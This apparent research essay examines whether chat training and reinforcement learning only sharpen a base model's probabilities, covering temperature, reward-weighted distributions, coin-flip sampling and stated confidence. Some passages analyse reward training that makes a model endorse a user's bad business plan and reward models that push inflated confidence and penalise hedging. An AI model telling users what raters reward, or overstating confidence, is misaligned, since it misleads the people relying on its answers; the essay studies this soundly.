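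Label smoothing, like temperature, acts on the gaps between logits. Huang and colleagues prove that its extra penalty tracks the average gap between the largest logit and the others. Much of the miscalibration from instruction tuning therefore seems to consist of logit gaps that grew too large, as we would expect if training only exaggerated the confidence a model expresses. But this doesn't show that the model tuned without smoothing had the right beliefs all along, because smoothing acts during training and produces different weights. The result fits equally well with the claim that ordinary tuning makes a model truly overconfident and smoothing prevents it.

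### Why repairing the letters may not repair the answers

Suppose a chat model has to choose between "(A) Paris" and "(B) Rome". At T = 1 it gives A a probability of 0.80, but on questions like this it is right only 64% of the time. At T = 2.5 the probability of A falls to 0.64, and the model is calibrated.

When the same question is asked without options, the model may begin with "Paris" (0.30), "It's" (0.25), "The" (0.25) or "Rome" (0.20), and after "It's" or "The" it always goes on to Paris. Its confidence in Paris is again 0.80 at T = 1. At T = 2.5 the four openings have probabilities of 0.27, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.23, so its confidence in Paris is 0.77. The temperature that corrected the model's confidence on the lettered question barely changes it on the open one because, as with the synonyms of "yes", temperature acts on each wording separately.

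Even an infinite temperature would lower the confidence in Paris only to 0.75. To reach 0.64, an engineer would have to group the sampled answers by meaning and then apply the temperature to the groups. This would correct the confidence in meanings without changing any token probabilities. Calibration over meanings and calibration over tokens are separate properties, so the 2022 result, which concerned next-token probabilities for listed options, doesn't extend to open answers without further evidence.

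Keeling and Street's objection about rephrased questions applies here too. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared six answers to one wording with one answer to each of six paraphrases, using a thousand questions from each of two collections. Sampling across paraphrases made uncertainty better at predicting which answers were wrong, without reducing accuracy. They call this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones calibration, but a model can improve at it while its stated confidence stays too high.

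They also split a model's total uncertainty into the spread of answers to each wording of a question and the differences between wordings. Suppose a base model says yes with probability 0.80 in one wording and 0.30 in another. With yes counted as 1 and no as 0, the differences between the wordings make up 25% of the total variance. If chat training sharpens both probabilities by a factor of 2.5, they become 0.97 and 0.11, and the share rises to 75%. A chat model could be far more sensitive to wording than its base model even if training had only sharpened it. A temperature of 2.5 would return the share to 25%, not to zero, because the base model's answers already depended on the wording.

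This makes it harder to say which probabilities a temperature is supposed to recover. Anthropic's researchers found a similar problem with the form of the options. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", their base models became less accurate and worse calibrated, and even the largest chose the new option too rarely. If the base model's probabilities change with the form of the question, restoring them restores the way the model tends to answer questions of that form, and it is doubtful that the model had a single credence for chat training to preserve.

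### One temperature for newer models

The evidence on newer models counts against a single temperature that works everywhere, though none of it repeats the 2022 experiment directly. Nakkiran and colleagues included Qwen3 and other models released in 2025, but they sampled only at T = 1 and didn't try to correct any model. Their clearest evidence is that chat-trained models that reason in steps tended to be underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on competition mathematics. If the correction is applied to the grouped answers, underconfidence requires a temperature below 1 and overconfidence requires one above 1, so a model with both faults would need a different temperature for each kind of mathematics.

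Kumaran and colleagues fitted and tested a single temperature for each model using only factual questions with four options, so their results can't show whether that temperature would work for another kind of task.

The full test would use a recent base model and its chat-trained version, which developers of open-weight models often publish together. A researcher would fit a temperature on one kind of question, apply the same temperature to several other kinds, and compare the two models' probabilities for each answer option. If they matched, the chat training would have amounted to a change of temperature. The mismatch in Huang and colleagues' accuracy figures already rules out an exact match for the models they tuned, but it is still unclear how close a single temperature can come.

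## Reinforcement learning compared with a colder base model

Instruction tuning changed which answers models ranked first, but it works by copying example responses. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalises what the model itself writes, and many researchers suspect that it produces little more than a colder base model. They suspect this most of training with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer to a problem, such as one in mathematics. The output distribution that such training aims for can be derived exactly, and it matches the base model at a lower temperature only for one unusual kind of reward.

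### The best distribution for a reward and a penalty

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from the one they started with. Let p(y) be the base model's probability of a whole answer y, q(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

`J(q) = sum_y q(y) r(y) - λ sum_y q(y) ln(q(y) / p(y))`

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, and λ is the penalty weight, a positive number that the developer chooses. To find the maximum, consider the distribution

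`q*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y) / λ) / Z`

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = λ(ln q*(y) − ln p(y) + ln Z). When we substitute this into J, the terms in ln p cancel, leaving

`J(q) = λ ln Z - λ sum_y q(y) ln(q(y) / q*(y))`

Only the second term, λ times the divergence of q from q*, depends on q. The divergence is zero when q equals q* and positive otherwise, so q* is the best distribution. It gives each answer a probability proportional to its base probability times exp(r/λ).

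An answer-level temperature, applied once to the probabilities of whole answers, raises each p(y) to the power 1/T and renormalises. (Deployed systems cool each token separately, which generally gives a different distribution.) Reward training has the same result only if

`r(y) = λ (1/T - 1) ln p(y) + constant`

To match a temperature below 1, the reward has to increase linearly with the base model's log-probability. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) proves the simplest case, where the reward is the log-probability itself, so the model is rewarded for writing what it was already likely to write. The best distribution is then the base model's distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/λ, where λ is the penalty weight. A weight of 1 gives a temperature of 0.5.

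A program that checks answers rewards correct ones, whatever probability the base model gave them. Suppose the base model gives four worked answers, A, B, C and D, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the checker gives A and C a reward of 1 and B and D a reward of 0.

| | A (right) | B (wrong) | C (right) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Base model, answer-level T = 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.300 | 0.133 | 0.033 |
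| Trained on the reward, λ = 1 | 0.535 | 0.148 | 0.268 | 0.049 |

The favourite has nearly the same probability in the last two rows, but training lifts C above B, while lowering the temperature pushes C further behind.

### A reversal that no temperature can produce

Reinforcement learning can also change which answer is most likely. Suppose a base model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the reward for the second is higher by 1, and the penalty weight is 1. The first answer's weight stays at 0.6, and the second's becomes 0.4 × 2.718, or 1.087. Dividing each weight by their total gives probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64.

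No positive temperature produces this result from the base model. Cooling raises the first answer's probability from 0.6 towards 1, and heating lowers it towards 0.5. In the trained model, the second answer remains more likely at every positive temperature, so none of them can restore the 0.6. The formula above gives T = −0.68, but a negative temperature makes likely answers unlikely.

The reversal happens because the reward advantage divided by λ exceeds ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. A smaller advantage would only narrow the gap, as a higher temperature does.

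Entropy falls from 0.971 bits to 0.939 both in this reversal and when the base model is cooled to T = 0.68, because the two resulting distributions contain the same two probabilities with the answers swapped. A fall in entropy during training is therefore not, by itself, evidence that training only sharpened the model.

### Sampling from a colder base model

If reinforcement learning in practice only sharpens, sharpening the base model without any training should work about as well. To test this, Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to sample whole answers from the base model's distribution raised to the fourth power, which is an answer-level temperature of 0.25. Normalising that distribution would mean summing over every possible answer, which is infeasible, so they used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the relative probabilities of two answers.

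1. Extend the answer by a block of 192 tokens, sampled from the base model at T = 0.25.
2. Pick a random position in the answer so far and resample everything from there to the end, which gives a rival version.
3. Calculate R, the fourth power of the ratio of the rival's base probability to the current version's, multiplied by a correction for how easily each version can be proposed from the other.
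4. Switch to the rival if R is at least 1, and otherwise switch with probability R.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, then add the next block, until the answer ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

If the two versions are equally likely to be proposed, a new version half as probable as the current one replaces it one time in 16. The procedure never checks whether the answer is right. Karan and Du estimate that it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

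They compared this with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, run on the training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The tests were 500 other MATH problems, 164 programming tasks (HumanEval) and 198 multiple-choice science questions (GPQA). The table gives the percentage correct with one answer per problem.

| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
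|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Each token cooled | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Whole answers cooled | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Each token cooled | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| | Whole answers cooled | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
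| | Each token cooled | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| | Whole answers cooled | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, cooling whole answers recovered 87% of GRPO's gain, and an ordinary low temperature recovered 67%. For both Qwen models, GRPO did better than cooling whole answers on mathematics but worse on programming, which it hadn't trained on. Cooled answers also beat GRPO's on a test of general helpfulness for all three models. The Phi results are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because that GRPO run barely improved the model's mathematics and made its programming worse. Phi had also already been through chat training, so it is a base model only in the sense that it came before GRPO.

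Karan and Du also calculated how probable each method's answers were under the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO's answers clustered at the highest probabilities. Sharpening would produce this pattern, but so would rewarding correct answers if the model's most likely answers were usually correct, so the result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Most of the follow-up work has tried to reduce the computation the method needs. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) approximates the sharpened distribution one token at a time and reports cutting delay by more than a factor of ten. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) resamples only where the model is uncertain about the next token.

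### Where sharpening runs out

Raising the exponent helps only if the base model's more likely answers also tend to be better. Tomihari and Sato show that as the exponent rises, the average reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance, under the sharpened distribution, between the reward and the base model's log-probability. In the two-answer example, if the second answer is correct, cooling to T = 0.5 lowers the share of correct answers from 40% to 31%. As a control, Tomihari and Sato ran Karan and Du's sampler on a network with random weights. It found answers with higher probability under the network, but none were correct.

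Sharpening whole answers also favours short ones, because every extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number no greater than 1. A ten-token answer with a probability of 0.9 at each step has a total probability of 0.35. A hundred-token answer with 0.98 at each step has a total of only 0.13, even though each of its tokens is more probable. Raising both totals to the fourth power increases the ratio between them from 2.6 to nearly 50.

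Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, ran the same reinforcement learning procedure with two different rewards, the base model's log-probability and the correctness of the answer. With the log-probability reward, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 63.5% on MATH500 and then collapsed to 19.6% by the end of training, although its training reward kept rising. When they left the end-of-answer marker out of the probability calculation, so that stopping early no longer raised the reward, the model finished at 60.0%. With the correctness reward, it finished at 66.9% and did not collapse.

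Mittal and colleagues conclude that sharpening during sampling works partly because the sampler never fully reaches its target distribution. Karan and Du's results are consistent with this conclusion. Their cooled answers averaged 679 tokens, against 600 for ordinary sampling, which would be odd if the sampler had fully reached a distribution that favours short answers.

Training on reward outperforms sharpening by more on harder problems. On three sets of competition problems, Mittal and colleagues found that Karan and Du's sampler did worse than ordinary sampling from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, while training with a reward for correct answers did best.

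Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for what reinforcement learning adds beyond sharpening. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition. Training raised the share of correct answers from 10.0% to 19.3%. On the 2025 problems, the sampler scored 13.75%, against 13.33% for always taking the most likely token. On the 2024 problems it scored 9.58%, below both ordinary sampling and always taking the most likely token.

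It did help on MATH500, but recovered only 18% of the gain from training, far less than the 87% Karan and Du found for a different model. Part of the difference probably comes from the baseline, because Zhang and colleagues sampled their base model at T = 0.6 with top-p 0.95, which already gave it some of the benefit of cooling.

The two models then wrote answers together. When their likeliest next tokens matched, the base model sampled the token, and when they differed, the hybrid used the trained model's choice. The likeliest tokens differed at about 4% of positions, and using the trained model's choices there raised the AIME score to 18.4%, 90.5% of the way from the base model's score to the trained model's. Using the base model's own likeliest token at such positions, after the same opening word, gave only 14.7%. So most of the benefit came from choosing different tokens rather than from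 choosing more decisively.

No positive token-level temperature can change which token is likeliest at a step, so cooling each token can't explain those disagreements. Cooling whole answers can sometimes explain them, because it takes into account how the text might continue. The evidence against an answer-level temperature is therefore the poor AIME result, which is inconclusive because a better sampler might have done better. The one used had trouble with long answers, 22.4% of which contained no final answer, compared with 12.2% under ordinary sampling.

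### Problems the base model could already solve

Another way to test whether training added new abilities is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only concentrated probability on answers the base model already gave, the base model's pass@k should catch up with the trained model's as k grows.

Base models can often match models trained with reinforcement learning when given enough attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the trained model led by 9.5 percentage points on a single attempt, but after 256 attempts it had solved 61.4% of the AIME problems and the base model had solved 61.6%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong at T = 0 before training and right afterwards. The base model solved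 all 29 within 64 attempts. In a test on only 30 problems, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that training improved Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points on one attempt, but the trained model solved fewer distinct problems than the base model in 64 attempts.

These results fit sharpening, but they don't establish it. In the table of four answers, the base model would also produce C before long, yet training reordered B and C. Catching up at a large k shows that the base model could write the right answer, but not that it was the model's most probable answer. Lowering the temperature would favour the right answer only if it was.

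The best evidence that reinforcement learning adds new abilities comes from problems the model repeatedly failed before training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on a family of synthetic puzzles that it never fully solved in 128 attempts. After several stages of reinforcement learning, the model solved all of them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that such gains arise because training perfects simple steps the model can already manage, which it can then chain into solutions it never wrote before.

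What looks like a new ability after reinforcement learning could be pure sharpening if the base model already favoured the right move at every step. Suppose a puzzle needs 20 steps, and at temperature 1 the model chooses the right move over a single wrong one with probability 0.6 at each step. It will solve the puzzle about once in 27,000 attempts, so 128 attempts would almost certainly all fail. Lowering the temperature to 0.14 would raise the probability of each right move to about 0.95, and the model would solve the puzzle about a third of the time. But if the right move had a probability of only 0.4 at just one of the 20 steps, the model would solve the puzzle at most about 2% of the time at any temperature.

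So the base model's success at a low temperature is better evidence about sharpening than its success in many attempts at a high temperature. Neither *RL Grokking Recipe* nor the explanation by simple steps settles the question for the puzzles. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the debate as unresolved and suggests that training mostly sharpens where the base model already succeeds but may add new behaviour near the edge of what it can do. It also cites a proof that this family of algorithms can make no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. The formula for q* has the same limit, since an answer with zero base probability stays at zero. But the softmax gives every string a nonzero probability, so in practice the limit is whether training samples a correct answer at all.

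### The fall in entropy

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a model's entropy falls during training with verifiable rewards, sometimes to a very low level, and that a steeper fall is associated with worse calibration. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that raising the sampling temperature during training only postpones this collapse. We would expect this if training keeps pushing towards rewarded answers, because the network can offset a higher temperature by widening the gaps between its logits.

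The reward doesn't seem to explain all of the fall in variety. When only correctness is rewarded, exp(r/λ) is the same for every correct answer, so the optimal distribution keeps their relative probabilities from the base model. As the penalty weight λ shrinks towards zero, the wrong answers disappear but the variety among the right ones remains. Zhang and colleagues' trained model was much less varied than this optimum. It gave 3.2 distinct openings in 16 responses, against 15.6 for the base model, and nearly always began with "Alright".

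A bias in the algorithm may be responsible. Tomihari and Sato cite an analysis which found that GRPO reinforces answers more strongly when they are already probable, which is a kind of sharpening that nobody asked for. The real result of training would then be part reordering by reward and part cooling by accident. Mittal and colleagues write the general case as

`q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1/T) exp(r(y) / λ)`

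where ∝ means "is proportional to". They set the exponent deliberately, and small amounts of extra sharpening helped only sometimes and only slightly.

The hybrid model's results suggest that the two parts can be separated. The hybrid kept nearly all of the trained model's accuracy and, with 256 attempts, solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, more than the trained model did. The hybrid's lead over the base model was within the margin of error.

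### Reward and evidence

The sharpening that training does is hard to treat differently from a temperature setting. Tomihari and Sato moved the sharpening from the sampler into the weights by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers to 500 problems, which they collected with Karan and Du's method. With ordinary sampling, the model's MATH500 score rose from 50.8% to 64.3%. In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), the trained model gained 11.6 points with a single answer, almost all of the 12.4 points that the untrained model gained by drawing 16 candidates. On the belief-change view, both kinds of sharpening change what the model believes. On the expression view, the weights can exaggerate a belief just as a temperature setting can, as in the example of the chat model with multiplied logits.

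If sharpening were a change of belief, it would also be an irrational one. Bayes's rule multiplies a prior probability by how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence, then renormalises. Squaring a probability multiplies the prior by itself, as if someone with a credence of 0.6 in a rumour counted her own opinion as a second, independent witness and moved to 0.69. This is a reason to prefer the expression view of sharpening, whether the sampler or the training does it. It isn't decisive, since people do sometimes become more confident without new evidence.

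Training on a reward also has the form of Bayes's rule, with exp(r/λ) in place of the likelihood, where r is the reward and λ is the penalty weight. In the reversal, the reward has the same effect as evidence that is 2.7 times as likely if the second answer is true as if the first is. When the reward comes from checking answers against the truth, it seems fair to say the model has learned something, and its new ranking of the answers may well reflect what it now believes. Even then, the strength of this "evidence" depends on λ, which the developer chose.

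The arithmetic is the same when the reward has nothing to do with truth. Suppose a user asks whether his business plan is sound, and the base model gives "No" a probability of 0.6 and "Yes" 0.4. If raters prefer encouraging answers by the same margin, the trained model will write "Yes" 64% of the time. On the belief-change view, it now thinks the plan is probably sound, although training gave it no information about any plan. On the expression view, it may still think the plan is bad and have learned which answer is rewarded. But a change in temperature can be defended as the same opinion on a stretched scale, and this change can't, because the output now favours the opposite answer.

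Much of the reordering in a real model doesn't involve any proposition. Zhang and colleagues examined the tokens their hybrid took from the trained model in 38 successful answers to problems the base model had failed 16 times. About three-quarters were changes of wording, and only 2.2% were changes to numbers. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain from training, and a preference for that word isn't a belief about mathematics. Other borrowed tokens change how the model reasons. In one answer, the base model would have continued after reaching a total of 809, but the trained model's "Wait" led to a check for double counting. A model that checks more often may reach different conclusions even if it started with the same beliefs.

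To find out whether a reversal changed the model's belief or only its answer, a researcher would have to look at outputs that weren't rewarded. If the trained model calls the business plan sound but advises the user's brother against investing in it, or gives the business a poor chance of surviving two years, the reward has probably changed only what the model tells the user. If its other answers have changed to match, the evidence that its belief changed is much stronger.

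## A coin flip, a stated number and a bet

We can estimate how likely a model thinks it is that a coin will land heads by asking it to simulate many flips and counting the heads, by asking it for a probability, or by offering it bets on heads at different prices. These methods often give different answers even at T = 1, and changing the temperature affects them very differently.

### Asking for a flip

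Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random coin flip in 200 separate calls at T = 1. It answered heads 85% of the time. When they asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

Another prompt told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it answered A all 200 times. With the probabilities swapped, it answered B all 200 times. So the model responded to the instruction, but only by picking the more likely option.

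Jang and colleagues measure the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Always answering A when the target is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B gives half of 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.30, and 85% heads from a fair coin gives 0.35. Over five targets, GPT-4o's average distance was 0.52. Seven changes to the prompt, including worked examples and instructions for a sampling algorithm, brought it no lower than 0.43. When the researchers asked in a single call for the probabilities, or for a list of twenty draws, the distance fell to 0.03.

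The prompt had already stated the target, though, so the model could have copied it. The lists weren't random draws either, because ten lists for the same target put their items in nearly the same order. A harder test used 100 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, and the prompt didn't contain the answer. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question as 100 different people, described by traits such as age, income and party. The pooled answers were on average 0.46 from the real survey results, while a single request for the distribution of answers came within 0.22, so the model had information about the spread of opinion that its individual answers didn't show. In a separate check, the model answered 100 pairings of a person with a question 50 times each, and 57 pairings produced the same answer every time.

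### The same flip before and after chat training

To find out where the failure comes from, Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their chat-trained versions on five targets, with 200 calls for each. The table gives the average distance from the target.

| Model | Base | Chat-trained | Gap before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
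| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

On the fair coin, Llama's distance rose from 0.05 to 0.41, equivalent to going from a 55:45 split to a 91:9 split. The base models weren't reliable samplers either, since all three missed the two uneven five-way targets by 0.30 or more. Chat training improved one result, bringing Llama from 0.15 away from the 70:30 target to within 0.02.

The base models saw three worked examples in their prompts and the chat models saw none, which could account for part of the gap. Jang and colleagues also ran an experiment that used the same prompt throughout. They took the change in Qwen's weights between the base and chat versions and added different amounts of it to the base model. The distance was 0.198 with none of the change, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it, so most of Qwen's gap comes from the weights.

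OLMo-2's developers release a model from every stage of training, and the distance grew at each stage, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after training on example responses, 0.411 after direct preference optimisation and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. More training doesn't always increase the distance. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra pretraining, mostly on code, sampled slightly better than the base model.

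### Why a higher temperature doesn't restore the coin

If chat training had only sharpened the probabilities, one higher temperature would restore all the targets. GPT-4o's logits rule this out. With the 70:30 instruction, the logit of A exceeded that of B by 14.75, so a 70:30 split needs a temperature of

`14.75 / ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 17.4`

OpenAI's interface allows a temperature of at most 2, at which the model would still answer B only about once in 1,600 calls. For a three-way target of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the top two logits differed by 3.75, and a temperature of about 7.3 would restore the ratio between those two options. For a target split equally between the options 1 and 5, the top two logits differed by 9.21, so no finite temperature would make those two options equally likely.

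A real system couldn't use such temperatures, because its output would fill with stray tokens. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* tested twelve models at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5. For most of them, the share of valid answers held steady up to T = 1.5 and collapsed above it. Within the usable range, raising the temperature brought the survey answers only slightly closer to the public's. On 13 of the Pew questions, the distance between GPT-4o's pooled answers and the public's fell by 0.016, from 0.479 at T = 1 to 0.463 at T = 1.5. Shuffling the options and rewording the question from call to call reduced it by 0.106 on the same questions.

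Jang and colleagues tested five newer chat models, and all of them could write a list with the right proportions. But over 200 fair coin flips, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same side every time, GPT-5.4 split about 70:30, and Gemini 3 Flash came close to even. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Claude always chose 47, while GPT-5.4 used 59 different numbers. Uniformly random choices would have included about 87.

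### What a frequency can show

If we read answer frequencies as credences, GPT-4o has a credence of 0.85 in heads at T = 1. If the flip is a single token, the same reading gives 0.97 at T = 0.5 and 0.70 at T = 2. It would be odd to conclude that the model thinks the coin is loaded, and odder still that lowering the temperature makes it think the coin is more loaded. The model was asked to produce an outcome, and producing one doesn't assert anything about the coin.

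Answering "Yes" to a question of fact does assert something. But Wagner and Abend pointed out that answer frequencies match a model's credences only if the model gives each answer in proportion to its credence in it. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* reports that models sometimes choose almost deterministically at temperatures above zero. They may, for example, always give the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the evidence most probable.

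This can badly mislead researchers who try to infer a model's prior beliefs by sampling. In one procedure, a researcher shows the model ten flips, asks for the coin's probability of heads, generates ten new flips from the answer, and repeats. If the model draws each answer at random from what it believes after seeing the flips, its answers in the long run follow its prior. If it always answers with the share of heads it has just seen, that share drifts until the flips are all heads or all tails, and then stays there. The researcher would conclude that the model expects every coin to land the same way every time. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* calls such a result a "false prior" and proposes a way to check first whether the model's choices are random or deterministic.

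Frequencies show what a system tends to write and, when each answer is one token, which answer the model ranks first. But when the model gives the same answer every time, they are little evidence of how strongly it believes that answer. GPT-4o's 200 answers of A would look the same whether the target was 0.7 or 0.99.

### Asking for a number

A stated probability is also sampled, so temperature can change it, but usually less than it changes a yes-or-no answer. For example, at T = 1 a model might answer "Yes" with probability 0.70 and, when asked for a number instead, write 70% with probability 0.6, 80% with probability 0.3 and 40% with probability 0.1, each as a single token.

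| Temperature | Share of "Yes" answers | Average stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

When a model answers only "Yes" or "No", the share of "Yes" answers is the only measure of how strong its belief is, so any change in the sampling distorts that measure. If the model instead writes its confidence as a number, temperature affects only which of several nearby numbers it writes. But at very high temperatures even unlikely numbers become common, and the average no longer reflects the original 70%.

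Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found this pattern in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained with reinforcement learning to predict news events. They collected ten forecasts for each of 296 questions at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. The average stated confidence stayed near 50% up to about T = 1.6. Over the full range, the share of forecasts that agreed with the most common one fell from 66% to 30%, so measuring confidence by agreement would suggest that it had fallen by more than half.

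The stable figure has a weakness, because each stated confidence applies to the forecast the model has just written. If ten forecasts of an election name four different winners, each with 50% confidence, the probabilities for the four add up to 200%, although they should total at most 100%. The average can stay at 50% even if the forecasts change completely. The model was also overconfident at every temperature tested.

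The stated confidence may be stable partly because it is mostly settled before the model writes anything. Sarfati and colleagues made a larger model from the same family answer immediately, without its usual reasoning, and recovered most of its final answers and confidence levels. If the sampled reasoning doesn't affect the number much, temperature can't either. They also trained probes on the 8B model's internal activity, which gave much better calibrated estimates of whether a forecast was right than the stated number did, so the network computes more about its own reliability than it states.

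Other recent evidence mostly supports the view that temperature has little effect on stated confidence. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence with a model's expected accuracy on a question, not with the correctness of one answer. Across three models and three datasets, its results for stated confidence were stable at the three temperatures tested. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) argues that a higher temperature can't repair calibration once a model's answers have collapsed onto a few values. This claim rests more on argument than measurement, because a full sweep would have needed 685,000 new generations at each temperature.

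*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that most of the models it tested as graders of other models' answers were worst calibrated at T = 0 and best at 0.7. Some of its methods measure confidence by how often repeated judgements agree. At T = 0 every repetition is the same, so such a method gives every judgement complete confidence. We would therefore expect this result from counting answers, and it needn't mean that stated confidence depends on temperature.

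### How training raises the stated number

A model's stated confidence can be stable and still be too high. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering common-sense questions. Models that had learned only from example responses used a wide range of scores, while versions with preference training mostly gave high ones.

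Leng and colleagues traced this overconfidence to the reward models, which stand in for human raters during training. They attached random confidence scores to pairs of responses, one of which people had judged better. The reward models rated a response higher when it came with a high confidence score than with a low one, whether or not it was the better of its pair. Training with such a reward teaches a model to state high confidence. Leng and colleagues then trained a reward model to favour high confidence only on the better responses. Using it in training reduced Llama 3 8B's calibration error on school mathematics by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points.

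Training can also change how confidently a model words its answers. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked nine chat models 284 multiple-choice questions with 49 different prompts, most of which invited the model to express its certainty or explain its reasoning. Confident phrases such as "I'm certain" appeared in 20% of responses, and hedges such as "maybe" in 14%. Of the answers with confident phrases, 47% were wrong. Base models preferred hedges, but the preference reversed after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

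The cause seems to be a penalty on hedging more than a reward for emphasis. A public reward model gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, confident phrases 0.82 and hedges −1.86. In the human preference data, hedges were also more common in rejected responses, but confident phrases were slightly more common in them too. Plain answers may make a model sound as sure as emphatic ones do, since people in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game relied on both about 90% of the time.

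Zhou and colleagues also raised the temperature to its maximum, and the models still wrote confident phrases more often than hedges, though the paper gives no figures for this test. We would expect this if training had reversed which of the two was more likely, because a higher temperature can't change which of two options is more likely at a single step. It can change which of two whole phrases is more likely, but it doesn't undo a learned tendency to avoid "maybe".

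Training can also change the stated number and the token probabilities by very different amounts. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with their tuned versions on three multiple-choice tests, using entropy scaled from 0 to 1 to measure the spread of the option probabilities. Two of the nine comparisons show this difference.

| Model and test | Version | Accuracy | Spread of options | Stated confidence |
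|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school science | Base | 82.2% | 0.188 | 49.2% |
| | Tuned | 82.2% | 0.173 | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | Base | 71.8% | 0.430 | 59.8% |
| | Tuned | 71.7% | 0.131 | 68.7% |

After tuning, Llama's stated confidence rose by 41 points, though its option probabilities hardly sharpened. Qwen's option probabilities sharpened a great deal, but its stated confidence rose by only 9 points. Tuning therefore didn't raise Llama's stated confidence by changing the temperature of its answers.

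The rise cut Llama's calibration error on this test from 0.330 to 0.085, because the base model had been very underconfident. But the tuned Llama's average stated confidence was between 90% and 92% on all three tests, while its accuracy ranged from 68% to 82%. Stated confidence that barely changes between easy and hard tests looks more like a habit of speech than a report of the model's credence.

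This complicates an older, more favourable result. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that chat models' stated probabilities were often better calibrated than probabilities estimated from ten sampled answers. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's calibration error was 0.140 when they counted answers and 0.054 when the model listed four guesses with a probability for each. In Proskurina and colleagues' study, the option probabilities of tuned models were at least as well calibrated as their stated confidence in all nine cases. Tian and colleagues tested larger models on open questions and had to estimate the probabilities from samples, so the results needn't conflict, but neither method is always better. Answer counts also depend on the sampler settings. For Claude, Tian and colleagues kept the default top-p of 0.7, which makes the model look more confident.

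### Offering a bet

A bet asks the model to act on its credence. Imagine a ticket that pays £1 if the coin lands heads and costs x pounds. A buyer with credence c in heads expects to gain c − x. Suppose the model answers with a single token, "Accept" or "Decline", and that the logit of "Accept" exceeds that of "Decline" by k(c − x), where k is a positive number that measures how strongly the model responds to the expected gain. Dividing the logits by T and applying the softmax gives

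`P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(-k * (c - x) / T))`

The table shows the result for a credence of 0.7 and k = 10.

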